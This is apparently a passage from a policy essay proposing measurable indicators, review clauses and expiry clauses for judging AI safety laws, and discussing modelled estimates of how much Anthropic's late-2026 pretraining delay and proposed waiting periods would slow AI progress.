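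| AI rules entrench the largest companies | Of new developers whose models reach half a law's computing threshold, the share that cross it within 18 months | The regulator, with a research group such as Epoch AI estimating the size of smaller models | The share falls by less than a tenth after the law | The share falls by at least a third |
| Safety laws drive developers out of a state | The share of covered developers' American technical staff who work in the state | The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics, from employers' payroll records | After two years, the share has changed within 2 points of the change at exempt AI companies | The share has fallen by at least 5 points more than at exempt companies |
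| Warnings raise investment in AI | Money flowing into AI investment funds in weeks with a planned warning, compared with similar weeks without one | University economists, from figures the funds publish | The difference is less than 0.1 percent of the funds' assets | Inflows are higher by at least 0.5 percent of assets |

Counting the companies that cross a threshold wouldn't be enough to detect entrenchment, because training gets cheaper and more companies can afford large models each year. Suppose that before a law, 20 newcomers get halfway to the threshold and 12 of them cross it. After the law, 30 get halfway and still only 12 cross, so the share of those newcomers who cross has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. Some may have stopped for lack of money, so the collector should ask each newcomer that stopped why it did.

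New York's RAISE Act would be a good first case for the indicator on departures. Its supporters and opponents still have a few weeks to agree on terms before it takes effect, and can use December's payrolls as the starting point. They should also set a minimum number of employees, so that if a developer has only 20 engineers in New York and three follow their manager to Boston, this isn't counted as an exodus. *zeshen's shortform* raises a similar problem with a wager that AI won't transform the American economy by February 2029. The proposer loses if the number of jobs in any occupational category falls by half. zeshen sided with the proposer on everything else but thought this condition risky because some categories are very small.

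For the indicator on warnings, safety groups would have to give up some control over when they publish. A group with a report ready could pick two possible weeks and let the economists toss a coin to choose between them. Over 40 reports, the weeks with and without a warning should be similar in other respects, such as the number of new AI products. But fund flows mostly reflect the decisions of people who buy shares, and a warning might influence a general or a venture capitalist months later. The result would also apply only to ordinary reports and open letters, because nobody can schedule a warning like Jacob Coxon's resignation.

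### Review and expiry clauses

Legislators can ignore all these indicators unless a law requires them to check. A review clause requires someone to evaluate the law by a set date. An expiry clause, often called a sunset clause, ends the law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress set the 1994 federal ban on certain semi-automatic weapons to expire after ten years, and let it lapse in 2004.

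A useful review clause would name the indicators, pay someone to collect them and give that person the power to demand data from companies and agencies. Collection should start before the law takes effect. Researchers who studied Europe's data protection law had to rely on whatever website records they happened to have gathered.

An expiry clause requires a law's supporters, rather than its opponents, to win the next vote. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate, so 41 senators could end a successful safety law by blocking its renewal. If the law had no expiry clause, 41 senators could keep it in force by blocking its repeal, even if it had clearly backfired. An expiry clause therefore makes most sense for a measure whose effects are very uncertain and whose accidental lapse would do little damage. The ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025 had an end date, but it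 was ten years away, which is a long time in AI.

An expiry date can also change a measure's effects. If Chinese investors expect Nvidia's best chips to return in 2029, they have less reason to pay for a factory that will take until 2029 to build. That would weaken one way controls might backfire. But Chinese buyers have seen Washington reverse itself several times and may not believe the date.

Passing a threshold should lead to a review rather than an automatic repeal. If American controls ended as soon as Chinese output reached 3 million, Beijing would have a good reason to exaggerate its output.

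### The estimate of Anthropic's training delay

A measure is easier to review when someone has estimated its effects beforehand. Anthropic created an opportunity for such an estimate on 30 November 2026, when it put off pretraining its next AI model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay would last at least six weeks, that no particular incident prompted it, and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to other projects, including alignment.

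The AI Futures Project put the six-week delay into its model of AI progress, and Lifland (2026) reported the result the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, about 5 to 7 percent of the length of the delay. The delay postpones one training run but doesn't stop Anthropic's research.

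The same model gives larger effects for waiting periods, during which a company can't use a new AI model to help develop the next one. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait. Lifland expects that keeping this up while AI took over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For this longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei would also let an agency lengthen the wait, and a review clause could require the agency to publish an estimate like Lifland's each time it did.

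These are medians from very wide ranges, and nobody will see how AI would have developed without the delay. Lifland also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, and a low figure for Anthropic's voluntary step supports the argument that companies should do more. But Lifland says the model probably underestimates the delay slightly, and people who disagree can dispute its assumptions or publish their own figure. Whether the six weeks were worthwhile also depends on what the reassigned employees achieve. Anthropic could let others check this by publishing, before pretraining starts in January, which security and alignment problems it meant to fix and which it has fixed.
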